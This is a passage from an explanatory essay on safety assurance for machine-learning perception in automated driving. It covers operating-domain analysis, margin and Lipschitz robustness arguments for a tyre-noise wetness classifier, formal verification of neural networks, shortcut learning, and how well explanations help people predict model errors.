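But fitting winter tyres does not make a road wet. In causal notation, do(*T* = winter) means that someone sets the tyre type and leaves everything else alone, and then

$$P(W > 0 \mid \text{do}(T = \text{winter})) = P(W > 0)$$

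A classifier that had learned to associate summer tyres with dry roads might report "dry" for a car on summer tyres in the rain. The causal model therefore suggests testing the classifier on cars with summer tyres on wet roads. Zou makes the same point about visibility. A predictive model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but engineers also need to know how worsening visibility itself affects safety.

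Structural causal world models add explicit constraints and probabilities to the causal relations, in a form that software can check. They are meant to help engineers trace hazards to their causes and derive safety requirements from them. Zou and colleagues illustrate the method with examples from autonomous driving. Such examples can show that engineers are able to apply the method, but not that it finds more of the relevant factors than an ordinary expert review. Showing that would require a comparison, for example between two teams that analyse the same function before the same road tests, one with causal models and one without.

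*Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022) presents an earlier causal model of how reduced friction affects the acceleration that a vehicle needs for its driving task, which is close to the concern of the tyre-noise project. Much work remains before the causal diagram can give usable predictions, because the paper leaves quantification to future work and includes only one vehicle. When several road users react to one another, the diagram can contain loops.

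Experts also have to draw the causal model, so they can leave things out of it. According to *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026), better-calibrated probabilities cannot make up for missing variables, omitted relations or a wrong structure. Still, having to write down everything that affects *W* may lead an expert to think of melting snow or a burst pipe. The causal model helps more clearly with the fourth premise of the robustness argument, that untested combinations behave like tested ones, because it gives reasons why two factors should or should not interact.

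### Factors that experts miss

In their 2024 position paper *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid object to how experts choose factors. People describe a domain in terms that make sense to them, such as fog and rain, but an ML function works on arrays of numbers, and the conditions that are hard for it may differ from those that are hard for people. Their example is a widely available object detector that labelled street art on a building as a bus, an error that a table of weather and lighting conditions would not lead anyone to test for. They warn that a more detailed description of the domain may fill a few gaps and create false confidence about the rest.

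They would prefer to examine the trained model to find where it works and where it fails, and then design safeguards for the failures. They say they do not know how feasible this is, and they report no experiment. Their objection is weaker in the tyre-noise case, where the experts began with the signal and the classifier was simple enough to inspect. For a deep neural network that uses a camera, it is a serious reason to doubt that an expert list is complete.

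*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) starts from data instead of expert analysis. This could reveal conditions that the experts had not thought of, but a condition that is rare on the road may be missing from both the data and the experts' list.

An analysis of operating conditions can omit even obvious factors. Hawkins and colleagues discuss a model that the AI company DeepMind built to detect acute kidney failure, which reportedly achieved impressive accuracy. A later analysis showed that 93.6% of the patients in the training data were male. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the developers should have required a balance between the sexes, because doctors would use the model for both. Any clinician could have named sex as a factor, so the failure probably came more from the lack of an explicit requirement than from a lack of medical knowledge.

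The most direct way to measure expert analysis would be to fix the list of factors before testing and count how many the engineers later had to add. Neither Burton and colleagues nor Shahbeigi and colleagues give this count, and both treat the first list as provisional. Burton and colleagues revised theirs after unexplained results on the road, and Shahbeigi and colleagues expect to recognise new factors as they add partial domains.

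A team can roughly estimate how many factors its experts have missed, without waiting for road tests, by a method ecologists use to count animals. Two groups of experts list the factors separately. If one group names 20, the other names 18, and 12 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 18 / 12 = 30. The two lists together contain 26 factors, so about four are probably missing.

The calculation assumes that the groups think independently and that every factor is equally easy to find. Experts with the same training tend to name the same factors and miss the same ones. If 17 of the factors overlapped, the estimate would be about 21, the same as the number on the combined list, so nothing would seem to be missing even if both groups had overlooked the same five factors. Close agreement is therefore weak evidence that a list is complete, unless the experts come from different backgrounds.

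### Intended and specified behaviour

Even a complete list of conditions does not specify what the function should do in them. Hawkins and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people implicitly want from a component and the explicit requirements that engineers use to build and check it. A human driver bridges this gap with judgement. For an ML function, engineers have to write that judgement into the requirements or leave it implicit in the training data.

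Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the process with a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The system-level requirement is that, at 50 metres, the detector identifies pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct position. For the ML model, this becomes a requirement that each bounding box be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box containing the whole pedestrian. The model must also detect people in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93 and recognise a person in any pose. Engineers can check these requirements more easily than the original, but "pedestrian" remains undefined and may or may not include someone in a wheelchair or pushing a bicycle.

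The 2018 collision in Tempe shows that such cases matter. According to Ryan and McDermid, the automated system repeatedly changed its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle, and lost information about her path each time. Engineers could have included "person with bicycle" in the domain model, but they would still have had to decide how the system should treat her.

The stop-sign example has a less obvious gap. Paterson and colleagues begin with three safety requirements. The detector must find a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of frames within 80 metres, report a non-existent one in fewer than 1% of frames, and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. They then use mean average precision to represent all three. This score measures position by how much the predicted box overlaps the true one in the image, calculated as the area the boxes share divided by the total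 area they cover.

Paterson and colleagues ask engineers to show that a box poor enough to fail the overlap score also violates the 1.2-metre limit. Safety depends on the converse, that every error beyond 1.2 metres makes the box fail the score, and this may not hold. Suppose a sign is 80 metres away and the predicted box has the right centre but is 10% too small in height and width. A car that judged distance by the size of the box would place the sign at about 89 metres, nearly 9 metres too far away. The box would still pass a common rule that accepts any overlap above 0.5, because its overlap is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

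Shahbeigi and colleagues have a similar problem with units. Their system-level analysis allows a sideways position error of up to 0.66 metres, and they use the same number as the limit on the detector's mean squared error. But mean squared error is in square metres here, and 0.66 square metres corresponds to a typical error of about 0.81 metres, which is more than the analysis allows. The limit also applies to an average, so individual errors could be larger still.

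Experts sometimes disagree on the right answer. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of a model that assessed retinal images. The model's errors fell by 30% when the researchers replaced labels from a majority vote of three specialists with labels that the same specialists had settled by adjudication.

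## Mathematical properties of the model

The second premise of the robustness argument is that the model responds smoothly to changes in its input. Engineers can sometimes prove this, whereas nobody can prove that a list of operating conditions is complete. A proof of smoothness covers input changes up to a certain size, so its value for a safety case depends on how much a different tyre or road changes the input.

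### Learning vector quantisation

The tyre-noise classifier, with its "dry" prototype and distance threshold, belongs to a family of methods called learning vector quantisation (LVQ). A recording's features are numbers, such as the strength of the sound in several frequency bands, that define a point in a space with one dimension per feature. During training, the algorithm positions prototypes for "dry" and "not dry" in this space to keep the two classes far apart. Burton and colleagues chose an adaptive variant, which also fits a polynomial that shifts the "dry" prototype based on information about the current situation.

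In symbols, the function reports "dry" exactly when

$$\lVert z - (w_0 + p(c)) \rVert \le t$$

Here *z* is the list of features, *w*₀ the "dry" prototype as the algorithm learned it, *c* the context, *p(c)* the shift and *t* the threshold. The double bars stand for Euclidean (straight-line) distance. For example, the distance between the points (1, 2) and (4, 6) is √(3² + 4²) = 5.

### The margin

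Suppose that the features of a wet-road sample lie at distance *d* from the current prototype *w*, and that *d* is greater than *t*. The function correctly reports "not dry". A disturbance then changes the features by an amount δ. According to the triangle inequality, a detour is never shorter than the direct route, so

$$d = \lVert z - w \rVert \le \lVert z + \delta - w \rVert + \lVert \delta \rVert$$

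The new distance is therefore at least *d* − ‖δ‖, which stays above the threshold *t* as long as ‖δ‖ is less than the sample's margin, *d* − *t*. No feature change smaller than the margin, in any direction, can produce a false "dry" for this sample.

In an invented example, *t* = 2.0 and *d* = 2.6, so the margin is 0.6. A feature change of 0.4 leaves the sample at least 2.2 from the prototype, and the output is still "not dry". If the polynomial also moves the prototype by 0.3, the distance could fall to 2.6 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 1.9, which is below *t*, so a correct output is no longer guaranteed. The output is wrong if the sample and the prototype move straight towards each other. If the sample moves straight towards the prototype's original position but the prototype moves at right angles to that line, the distance is about 2.22 and the output is still correct.

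Feature changes and prototype shifts thus use up the same margin. This matters for the tyre-noise function because its adjustment sometimes moved the "dry" prototype towards the non-dry samples. Engineers have to calculate the margin from the shifted prototype for every context in the domain model.

A polynomial is smooth but can be very sensitive to its input. Suppose the context is the car's speed *v* in km/h and the prototype moves by 0.0001*v*². If the speed signal reads 10 km/h too high, the prototype is off by 0.21 at 100 km/h and by 0.41 at 200 km/h. Polynomials can also grow rapidly outside the range of the training data, so a context the team never recorded could shift the prototype a long way.

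Engineers can increase the margin by lowering the threshold. Lowering *t* from 2.0 to 1.7 raises the wet sample's margin from 0.6 to 0.9, but the function then reports "not dry" for dry roads whose samples lie between 1.7 and 2.0 from the prototype. Burton and colleagues used precision and recall for each class to find suitable thresholds.

### Continuity and sensitivity

Burton and colleagues' claim that the classifier has no discontinuities (sudden jumps) does not apply to the answer it reports, which flips at the threshold. Any classifier that gives both answers must switch between them somewhere, so safety depends on how far real wet-road samples stay from that boundary. The tyre-noise paper does not give those distances.

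Nor does continuity set the classifier apart from neural networks, most of which have no jumps either until the final choice between classes. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and replaces negative numbers with zero, and each of these operations is continuous. Neural networks and prototype classifiers differ in how sensitive they are and how precisely engineers know it. The usual measure is the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number *L* for which

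$$\lVert f(x) - f(y) \rVert \le L \, \lVert x - y \rVert \quad \text{for all } x, y$$

A function with Lipschitz constant *L* = 3 can enlarge a change in its input by a factor of at most three. For the distance to a fixed prototype, the triangle inequality gives *L* = 1. For a network of ten layers, each of which can stretch a change by a factor of up to 2, the simplest upper bound on *L* is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The true constant may be far smaller, because successive layers seldom have their greatest stretch in the same direction. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) notes that calculating the constant exactly is NP-hard even for networks with two layers, which means that nobody knows an efficient general method.

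Premise 2 is therefore easier to defend if it is narrowed to the claim that the distance's sensitivity to the features is small and engineers know its value. A low constant *L* is not enough by itself, because a function that always outputs "not dry" has *L* = 0 but is useless.

### From the features back to the sound

The margin applies to features, but disturbances such as electrical hiss enter through the microphone, and feature extraction can amplify them. Suppose one feature is the base-10 logarithm of the energy in a frequency band. Hiss that adds 0.001 to an energy of 1 changes this feature by about 0.0004. In a quiet band with an energy of 0.0001, the same hiss changes it by about 1.04, more than the margin of 0.6. The logarithm is continuous for every positive energy, but no single Lipschitz constant holds as the energy approaches zero.

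Khan and colleagues prove that if a classifier tolerates feature changes up to ε, and the feature extractor has a Lipschitz constant *L*, the whole system tolerates changes up to ε/*L* in the raw input. This holds because the extractor turns an input change of ε/*L* into a feature change of at most ε. With *L* = 3, for example, a feature tolerance of 0.6 gives an input tolerance of 0.2.

Scaling the features down does not increase the tolerance. Halving every feature halves *L*, but it also halves the distances between samples and prototypes, so the ratio of distance to *L* stays the same. If the features discard too much information, a dry road and a wet road can map to the same point. Burton and colleagues set out to confirm that their processing did not map dry and non-dry signals to similar features.

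Khan and colleagues tried to train a neural network to be a less sensitive feature extractor. They added random noise to each training image to make a neighbouring image, and penalised the network if the distance between the two images' features was more than 0.032 times the distance between the images themselves. They then placed a prototype classifier on top and attacked the whole system with projected gradient descent, which searches step by step for a small change that causes an error. On handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with changes of up to 0.2 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, the system kept about 53% accuracy, while the accuracy of systems without the penalty fell almost to zero.

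However, the penalty did not enforce its limit. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, 95% of the sampled pairs exceeded the limit, and the average stretch was 0.081. The true Lipschitz constant must be higher than this average. Khan and colleagues therefore call the robustness empirical and do not claim to certify it. The penalty also reduced accuracy on unaltered images, from 76.4% to 67.2% for the prototype classifier on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs.

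### Tests and certificates for prototype classifiers

Most published robustness results for LVQ concern images, but they show which properties of a prototype classifier matter for robustness. In *Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks*, Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues (2019) ran nine attacks on three kinds of LVQ model and two neural networks that classify MNIST digits. The table gives the percentage of digits that each model still classified correctly under the most successful attack of each type. The LVQ models shown are the versions with several prototypes per digit.

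| Model | Unaltered images | Euclidean change up to 1.5 | Each pixel changed by up to 0.3 | Up to 12 pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 99 | 50 | 0 | 73 |
| Neural network trained on attacked images | 99 | 52 | 93 | 1 |
| Generalised LVQ | 95 | 68 | 5 | 79 |
| Generalised tangent LVQ | 97 | 77 | 4 | 85 |
| Generalised matrix LVQ | 93 | 3 | 0 | 18 |

The ranking depends on the type of change. The network trained on attacked images withstood small changes to every pixel but failed when an attacker made large changes to a few pixels. The claim that a model is robust is therefore incomplete without the kind and size of the change.

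The matrix variant also maximises a margin, but it did poorly. It measures distances after transforming the image with a learned matrix, so a large margin after the transformation can correspond to a tiny one in the image. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that the margin has to lie in the same space as the attack. The tyre-noise classifier also measures distance after a transformation, which is a reason to test it with noise in the sound as well as in the features.

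More prototypes improved accuracy and robustness. With one prototype per digit, generalised LVQ classified 83% of unaltered images correctly and 49% under Euclidean attacks. With more prototypes, it reached the 95% and 68% shown in the table. The single "dry" prototype in the tyre-noise function generalised poorly, and additional prototypes might have helped, though results on digit images are only weak evidence about sounds.

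A failed attack does not prove robustness, because a better attack may succeed. Khan and colleagues cite a re-examination of 49 published defences in which stronger attacks lowered the reported accuracy in all but one case, and by more than 30 percentage points in eight. A certificate avoids this problem by proving that no change below a stated size can alter the answer. Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann, in *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms*, derived one in 2020 for classifiers that choose the class of the nearest prototype:

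$$\varepsilon(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert x - w^- \rVert - \lVert x - w^+ \rVert\right)$$

Here *w*⁺ is the nearest prototype of the right class and *w*⁻ the nearest of any wrong class. Changing the input by *r* can lengthen the distance to *w*⁺ and shorten the distance to *w*⁻ by at most *r* each, so the gap between the two distances shrinks by at most 2*r*. This explains the factor of one half. The tyre-noise rule has no such factor because its threshold is fixed. Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann define this margin as the distance every prototype may move without altering the answer, and prove that input changes smaller than the margin also leave the answer unaltered.

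One generalised LVQ model measured distance by the largest change in any pixel, which matches an attack that may alter every pixel slightly. With changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, the certificate guaranteed an error rate of at most 20.58% on MNIST, and an attack produced errors on 16.39%, so the true worst case lies between the two. The 2019 model used Euclidean distance, and the same kind of attack reduced its accuracy to 5%. The prototype classifiers withstood attacks well only when their distance measure matched the type of disturbance.

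The training objective matters too. Generalised LVQ minimises the average of

$$\mu = \frac{d^+ - d^-}{d^+ + d^-}$$

where *d*⁺ and *d*⁻ are the distances to the nearest right and wrong prototypes. The value is negative for a correct answer and falls further as the right prototype's lead grows, so training favours large margins. Robust soft LVQ, a variant that optimises class probabilities instead, made only 1.70% errors on unaltered digits but failed on every digit under attack. An argument for robustness therefore needs more than the fact that a model uses prototypes.

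The certificate takes little extra computation because the classifier has already computed both distances. Randomised smoothing, a method for neural networks, needed 100,100 evaluations and about 15 seconds for one CIFAR-10 image. A car could check the margin of every sample while driving and choose the safe default when the margin is small. However, on MNIST, a rule that rejected every image with a margin below 0.3 turned away about 20% of genuine images.

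The simple formula can also greatly underestimate robustness. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, Voráček and Hein (2022) showed how to calculate the exact smallest harmful change for classifiers that use Euclidean distance. For one MNIST model and changes of up to 1.58, the formula certified 34.4% of the digits, but the exact figure was 67.1%. Their own model reached 73.0%, compared with 62.8% for the best neural network with a deterministic certificate in their comparison. Prototypes that work directly on pixels do badly on more varied images. The pixel-based LVQ model of Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann misclassified 59.35% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, so a certificate would have had little practical use.

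### Formal verification of neural networks

Engineers can apply formal verification to a neural network, using software to try to prove that a property holds for every input in a specified region. The basic method starts with a range for each input and calculates the possible output range of each neuron in turn. For example, a neuron might compute 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ and replace negative results with zero. If *x*₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and *x*₂ between 0.4 and 0.6, its output lies between 1.2 and 1.8. If the lowest possible score of the right class at the end of the network exceeds the highest possible score of every other class, the network is proven to classify every input in the region correctly.

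Ranges calculated this way are often too wide. If *x* lies between 0 and 1, the method gives a range from −1 to 1 for *x* − *x*, although the answer is always 0. A failed proof may therefore mean the network is unsafe or merely that the calculation is too coarse. Better tools track how neurons depend on one another and split the region into smaller parts until they find a proof, find a counterexample or run out of time.

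An annual competition compares tools for verifying neural networks. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report eight teams and 25 benchmarks. By the summer of 2026 there were eleven teams. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a typical task in which a tool is given an MNIST classifier, an input image, a limit on how much the image may change, and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

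The winning tool in 2026, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds on the neurons with repeated splitting. It supports convolutional and recurrent networks as well as transformers, the architecture behind large language models. The benchmarks that another entrant attempted range from small networks for aircraft collision avoidance to VGG-16, an image classifier whose standard version has about 138 million weights. Network size alone is a poor guide to what a tool can prove, because a tool may succeed on a large network for a tiny region around one image but fail on a much smaller network if the region is wide.

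The proof needs a confidence argument because many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, whereas the deployed network rounds its numbers. Earlier verification competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the specification slightly, so two tools could both count as correct when one proved a property and the other refuted it. In 2026 the organisers checked each counterexample against the exact limits on the input. A counterexample that met the output condition only within a tolerance of 0.0001 could not overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that cases very close to the boundary may still depend on the software that runs the network.

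The standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. ECSS's *Machine learning qualification handbook* (2023), a draft for European space projects, covers robustness to input variation in its guidance on model testing. The draft excludes software of the highest criticality and states that existing software requirements do not suit learning systems.

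Changes in brightness, blur and rotation are closer to real operating conditions than arbitrary small changes to pixels, but they are hard to describe as small pixel changes. Adding 0.1 to each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image gives a Euclidean change of √(784 × 0.1²) = 2.8, which exceeds the limit of 1.58 in the certificates above. A region large enough to include the brighter image would also include many meaningless images, and the network would have to give them all the same label to be certified.

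Engineers can instead describe the change by the one quantity that varies. An image *x* with added brightness *b* is *x* + *b*, so the region to verify is a line rather than a ball. Gradual blur also follows a line, from the sharp image to the blurred one. Rotation is harder because each pixel depends nonlinearly on the angle. A tyre-noise microphone that loses sensitivity with age multiplies the signal by a single factor, which engineers could treat like brightness.

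Weather has no such simple formula. Engineers could put a learned simulator of rain in front of the classifier and verify the two together. VNN-LIB 2.0, the specification format that the competition introduced in 2026, can describe several networks in one property. The proof would hold only for simulated rain, so engineers would still need evidence that real rain changes the input in the same way.

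### From sample points to the whole domain

The wet-asphalt sample lies 2.6 from the "dry" prototype and has a margin of 0.6. The features of wet cobbles might lie 3.0 from this sample and only 1.8 from the prototype, so the function would report "dry". The proof for wet asphalt would still be correct, because it covers only points within 0.6 of the asphalt sample. Feature changes smaller than 0.2 could not alter the wrong answer for cobbles. A certificate establishes that the answer stays the same near a point, but engineers need separate evidence that the answer at that point is right.

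Certifying more samples increases coverage only slowly. If there are ten features, each ranging from 0 to 10, the feature space has a volume of 10¹⁰, while a ball of radius 0.6 has a volume of about 0.015. A million such balls, even without any overlap, would fill about 0.00015% of the space. Real tyre sounds occupy only part of this space, so the balls may cover a much larger share of the sounds that matter. But nobody can calculate that share without knowing which sounds can occur, and that knowledge has to come from the domain model.

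A robustness certificate can still fail to cover barely visible changes when it uses a distance that better matches human perception. Voráček and Hein built a prototype classifier for CIFAR-10 with such a distance, calculated by a neural network, and certified 40.5% of the images at the radius they used for comparison. When they attacked the same classifier with barely visible changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, its accuracy fell to zero. The certificate remained valid for the neural network's distance but gave no protection against changes limited only by their size per pixel.

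A tool can prove a property for a whole range of operating conditions when the model's inputs describe those conditions. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks take five numbers, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft, so a range of inputs corresponds to a range of physical situations. The tyre-noise classifier takes a sound, so a comparable proof would need a reliable description of how each condition changes that sound.

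For a factor that varies gradually, a limit on sensitivity could provide part of this account. Suppose tread depth ranges from 8 millimetres on a new tyre to 1.6 on a worn one, and engineers know that a one-millimetre difference changes the distance to the "dry" prototype by at most 0.5. If every tested wet-road sample has a margin of at least 0.6, each test covers tread depths up to 1.2 millimetres on either side. Three well-placed tests cover the whole range, as long as nothing else changes.

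This becomes impractical when many factors vary together. Suppose ten factors behave like tread depth and share the same margin. Each can use only 0.06 of it, so a test covers 0.12 millimetres (or the equivalent) on either side, and each factor needs 27 values. A simple grid would contain 27¹⁰, or about 200 trillion, combinations. Engineers could run fewer tests if they showed that some factors have little effect or that their effects cancel out. Showing this requires knowledge of the physics, because the classifier's equations do not contain tread depth or tyre pressure.

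Factors such as road surface type don't vary gradually, so engineers have to test each type or give a physical reason why it should sound like one they have tested. Burton and colleagues used the classifier's continuity to justify considering fewer dimensions in their coverage analysis, which significantly reduced the number of field tests. For tread depth, this reduction is justified only if tyre noise also changes gradually as the tread wears, which engineers have to establish through acoustics or measurement.

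## Expert inspection of what the model has learned

The third premise of the robustness argument is that what the model has learned matches known physics. A proof of smoothness cannot establish this, so experts have to look inside the model.

### Reading the tyre-noise classifier

The experts in Burton and colleagues' project could check the prototypes because a prototype has the same form as the features that engineers extract from a recording. An acoustics expert can therefore read a prototype in much the same way as those features.

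Experts can also read individual decisions. The squared distance between a sample *z* and the "dry" prototype *w* is a sum with one term for each feature:

$$d^2 = \sum_k (z_k - w_k)^2$$

In an invented example, the prototype has energies of 3.0, 2.0 and 1.0 in a low, a middle and a high frequency band, and a wet-road sample has 3.2, 2.5 and 3.0. The squared differences are 0.04, 0.25 and 4.00, so the distance is √4.29, or about 2.07. This exceeds the threshold of 2.0, so the function outputs "not dry". The high band contributes 93% of the squared distance, which an expert who expects spray to add high-frequency noise would find plausible. If nearly all of the squared distance came from one narrow low band, the expert might suspect a rattle in the test car.

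Experts can also interpret the polynomial that shifts the "dry" prototype. Tyres get louder as a car speeds up, so if the polynomial takes speed as an input, it should raise the expected energy as speed increases. A term with the wrong sign would suggest a coincidence or a gap in the training data. Burton and colleagues report that this kind of analysis uncovered potential error patterns, but they do not say how many experts examined the prototypes, what would have counted as implausible, or whether the experts rejected any.

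The argument from physics to robustness depends on what causes the sound. Tyres throw up water on any wet road, and the spray makes a noise. If the model relies on that noise, it should still recognise a wet road when the tyre or the surface is new to it. But even a model that had learned exactly the right physics could miss a wet road if the spray is too quiet to detect. For example, a car moving at walking pace over a thin film of water may produce hardly any spray.

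### Accidental cues

A model can also reach the right answers through a cue that happens to accompany the cause in the training data. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, created this situation deliberately. They trained neural networks to tell five kinds of sound apart, with 500 clips of each. Every clip of liquid also contained a woman speaking in one version of the data, and none did in the other. The clips of the other four sounds were the same in both.

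The network trained on liquid clips with speech scored 0.847 on test clips that also contained speech, but only 0.579 on clips without it. The score is the average of the share of liquid clips and the share of other clips that the network classifies correctly, so guessing would score 0.5. A network trained without the speech scored 0.829 on the clips without speech, so the task was not too hard.

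Networks trained on applause with laughter, birds with wind, and cars with male speech also did significantly worse without the accompanying sound. A network trained on dogs with clocks did not, so networks do not always learn to use a coincidental sound in the training data as a cue.

An ordinary test would have missed the problem, because engineers usually test on a set-aside part of their recordings, which contains the same coincidences as the rest. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes this as common across popular datasets, and notes that explanation-based audits have repeatedly found hidden faults in highly accurate models.

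### Explanations for neural networks

A deep neural network has too many weights for anyone to read, so engineers rely on substitutes. The most common is a heat map, which marks the parts of an input that influenced the output. One simple version uses the gradient, the rate at which the score *S* for a class changes with each part of the input *x*:

$$E(x) = \frac{\partial S(x)}{\partial x}$$

For *S* = 3*x*₁ + 0.1*x*₂, the map would be bright at *x*₁ and dim at *x*₂. Other methods cover parts of the input and record how the output changes. Either way, the map shows where the influential parts are, but not what the network detected there. A bright patch on the letters of a stop sign could mean that the network responds to their shape or to their colour.

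Concept-based explanations use words that people know. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) replaced the last layer of a network that plans a car's path with a layer that scores several named concepts, such as "close to cyclist". A further layer chooses the path from these scores alone, so the scores are a real part of the decision. The names are less reliable. On held-out data, the concepts had an average precision of only 23%, so most detections of a concept were wrong.

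Prototype networks come closest to the tyre-noise classifier. They compare parts of an image with parts of training images, so that the display might match a bird's wing with similar wings. Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2025), in *EPIC*, added such a display to existing networks without changing their answers. If *v* is the network's list of features and *A* the weights of its last layer, then for any invertible matrix *U*

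$$A v = (A U^{-1})(U v)$$

The right-hand side gives the same output from a different list of features, *Uv*. Borycki and colleagues trained *U* so that each new feature responded to something recognisable. Before this training, the example images for a feature looked unrelated, and afterwards they looked coherent. The training did not change the network, so coherent example images don't show that the network learned in recognisable concepts, only that someone found a way to describe it in those terms.

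### Maps that hardly depend on the model

The tyre-noise classifier produces its answer by calculating the distance to the prototype. A heat map is a separate calculation about the network, and it can be misleading. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested such maps by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map of what influenced its answer should change.

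Randomizing the network's weights changed the maps from plain gradients and from Grad-CAM, a method that locates influential regions through a late layer of the network. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed the same however much of the network was randomized. With two further methods, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, although the positive and negative values no longer matched the original map. An edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, produced very similar pictures. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, and Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits.

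*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) qualified the result. In images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed a modified test. The test's outcome therefore depends partly on the task, though the critics agreed that nobody should debug a model with a map that doesn't depend on it. Researchers still use the test. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the maps of a new image classifier changed greatly when its weights were randomized. A map that passes must depend on the model, but it can still leave out an important influence.

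### Equal scores, different behaviour

A good test score does not determine what a model has learned, which is one reason inspection matters. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues showed this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained the same image classifier 50 times on the same photographs and varied only the random seed, which sets details such as the starting weights. On ordinary test images, accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The ordinary scores did not reliably predict which networks would do best on the pixelated images.

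The same thing happened with ten networks that detect diabetic eye disease, which differed only in the random start of their final training stage. Their results varied more on pictures from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. There were only 287 such pictures, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but a statistical test suggested that the smaller sample did not fully explain the difference.

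An inspection is therefore evidence about one trained model. If engineers retrain the tyre-noise function, they need to inspect the new prototypes even if its accuracy stays the same. For neural networks, *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) describes a method by Hinns and colleagues that compares the explanations of several models from the same training process. If the explanations differ, the data do not determine what the models rely on.

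Agreement between the models is harder to interpret, because they may all have learned the same accidental cue. D'Amour and colleagues mention a network for skin lesions that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. The ink predicted cancer in the training data, so retraining with a new seed would probably not have removed the fault.

### Whether explanations help people predict failures

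A faithful explanation is useful to a reviewer only if it helps them notice when the model is wrong. Borycki and colleagues showed people an image and an explanation of the network's answer, and asked whether the answer was right. Sixty people took part for each of two image collections, and each person answered 20 questions. The table gives the share of correct judgements for their method and for Grad-CAM.

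| Images | Method | When the network was right | When the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied photographs | EPIC | 64% | 45% |
| Varied photographs | Grad-CAM | 71% | 45% |
| Bird species | EPIC | 61% | 29% |
| Bird species | Grad-CAM | 72% | 33% |

People who were shown EPIC's explanations of bird images believed 71% of the network's wrong answers and 61% of its right ones, so their approval was, if anything, slight evidence of a mistake. Most were presumably not bird experts, and an ornithologist might have done better.

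In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used curves, which are closer to sound than images are and prevent people from relying on what they can recognise. A simulated AI classified each curve by whether it contained a certain peak or a certain valley, and a heat map marked the place. After 20 practice trials, 200 participants predicted the AI's answers to 20 new curves. They were correct 69% of the time when the map marked exactly the right place, 54% when only 70% of the marked area was right, and 53% when only 55% was right. The last two scores are close to guessing.

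Even with perfect maps, only 14 of 51 participants could name the rule. Participants' ratings of the explanations were related to their success only when the maps were fully correct, so a reviewer who finds a heat map helpful may be no better at predicting the model than one who does not. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) offers a likely reason for such results. Heat maps, however faithful, did not help people predict an image classifier when the important regions of different classes looked alike, because people needed to know what the classifier detected in those regions as well as where the regions were.

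By contrast, *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026) reports that 17 participants identified 88% of a model's correct answers and 91% of its incorrect ones. The model answered questions about documents and displayed the part of the page it had used, so participants could try to read the answer there themselves. Using the explanations alone, they found the right answer in 88% of cases when the model was correct and 15% when it was wrong. An engineer looking at the features of a tyre sound cannot independently check whether the road was wet unless someone recorded its condition.

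Evidence from driving is more limited. In *ACTER* (2024), people studied crashes of a simulated highway-driving agent with descriptions of how different actions could have prevented them. They rated these explanations as more useful than a simpler kind and felt more confident, but the explanations did not help non-experts diagnose the failures. *FSDAM* (2025) presents a model that predicts where a driver should look and explains this in words. In some cases, the model described the manoeuvre correctly but marked the wrong part of the scene, so the text sounded reasonable but did not match the visual evidence.

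### Persuading reviewers and finding faults

These results support a serious objection to using inspection as safety evidence. A plausible explanation may persuade a reviewer without being faithful to the model, especially if the reviewer already expects to accept the safety case. The objection is well supported for lay people shown heat maps but less certain for safety assessors, because none of these experiments asked professional reviewers to judge a safety case.

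Defenders of inspection can reply that its main use is to find faults and choose tests. Burton takes a similar position. He warns that such measures may not directly capture the properties that lead to errors, but says they can strengthen other analyses, as when engineers use heat maps to study inputs the model failed on.

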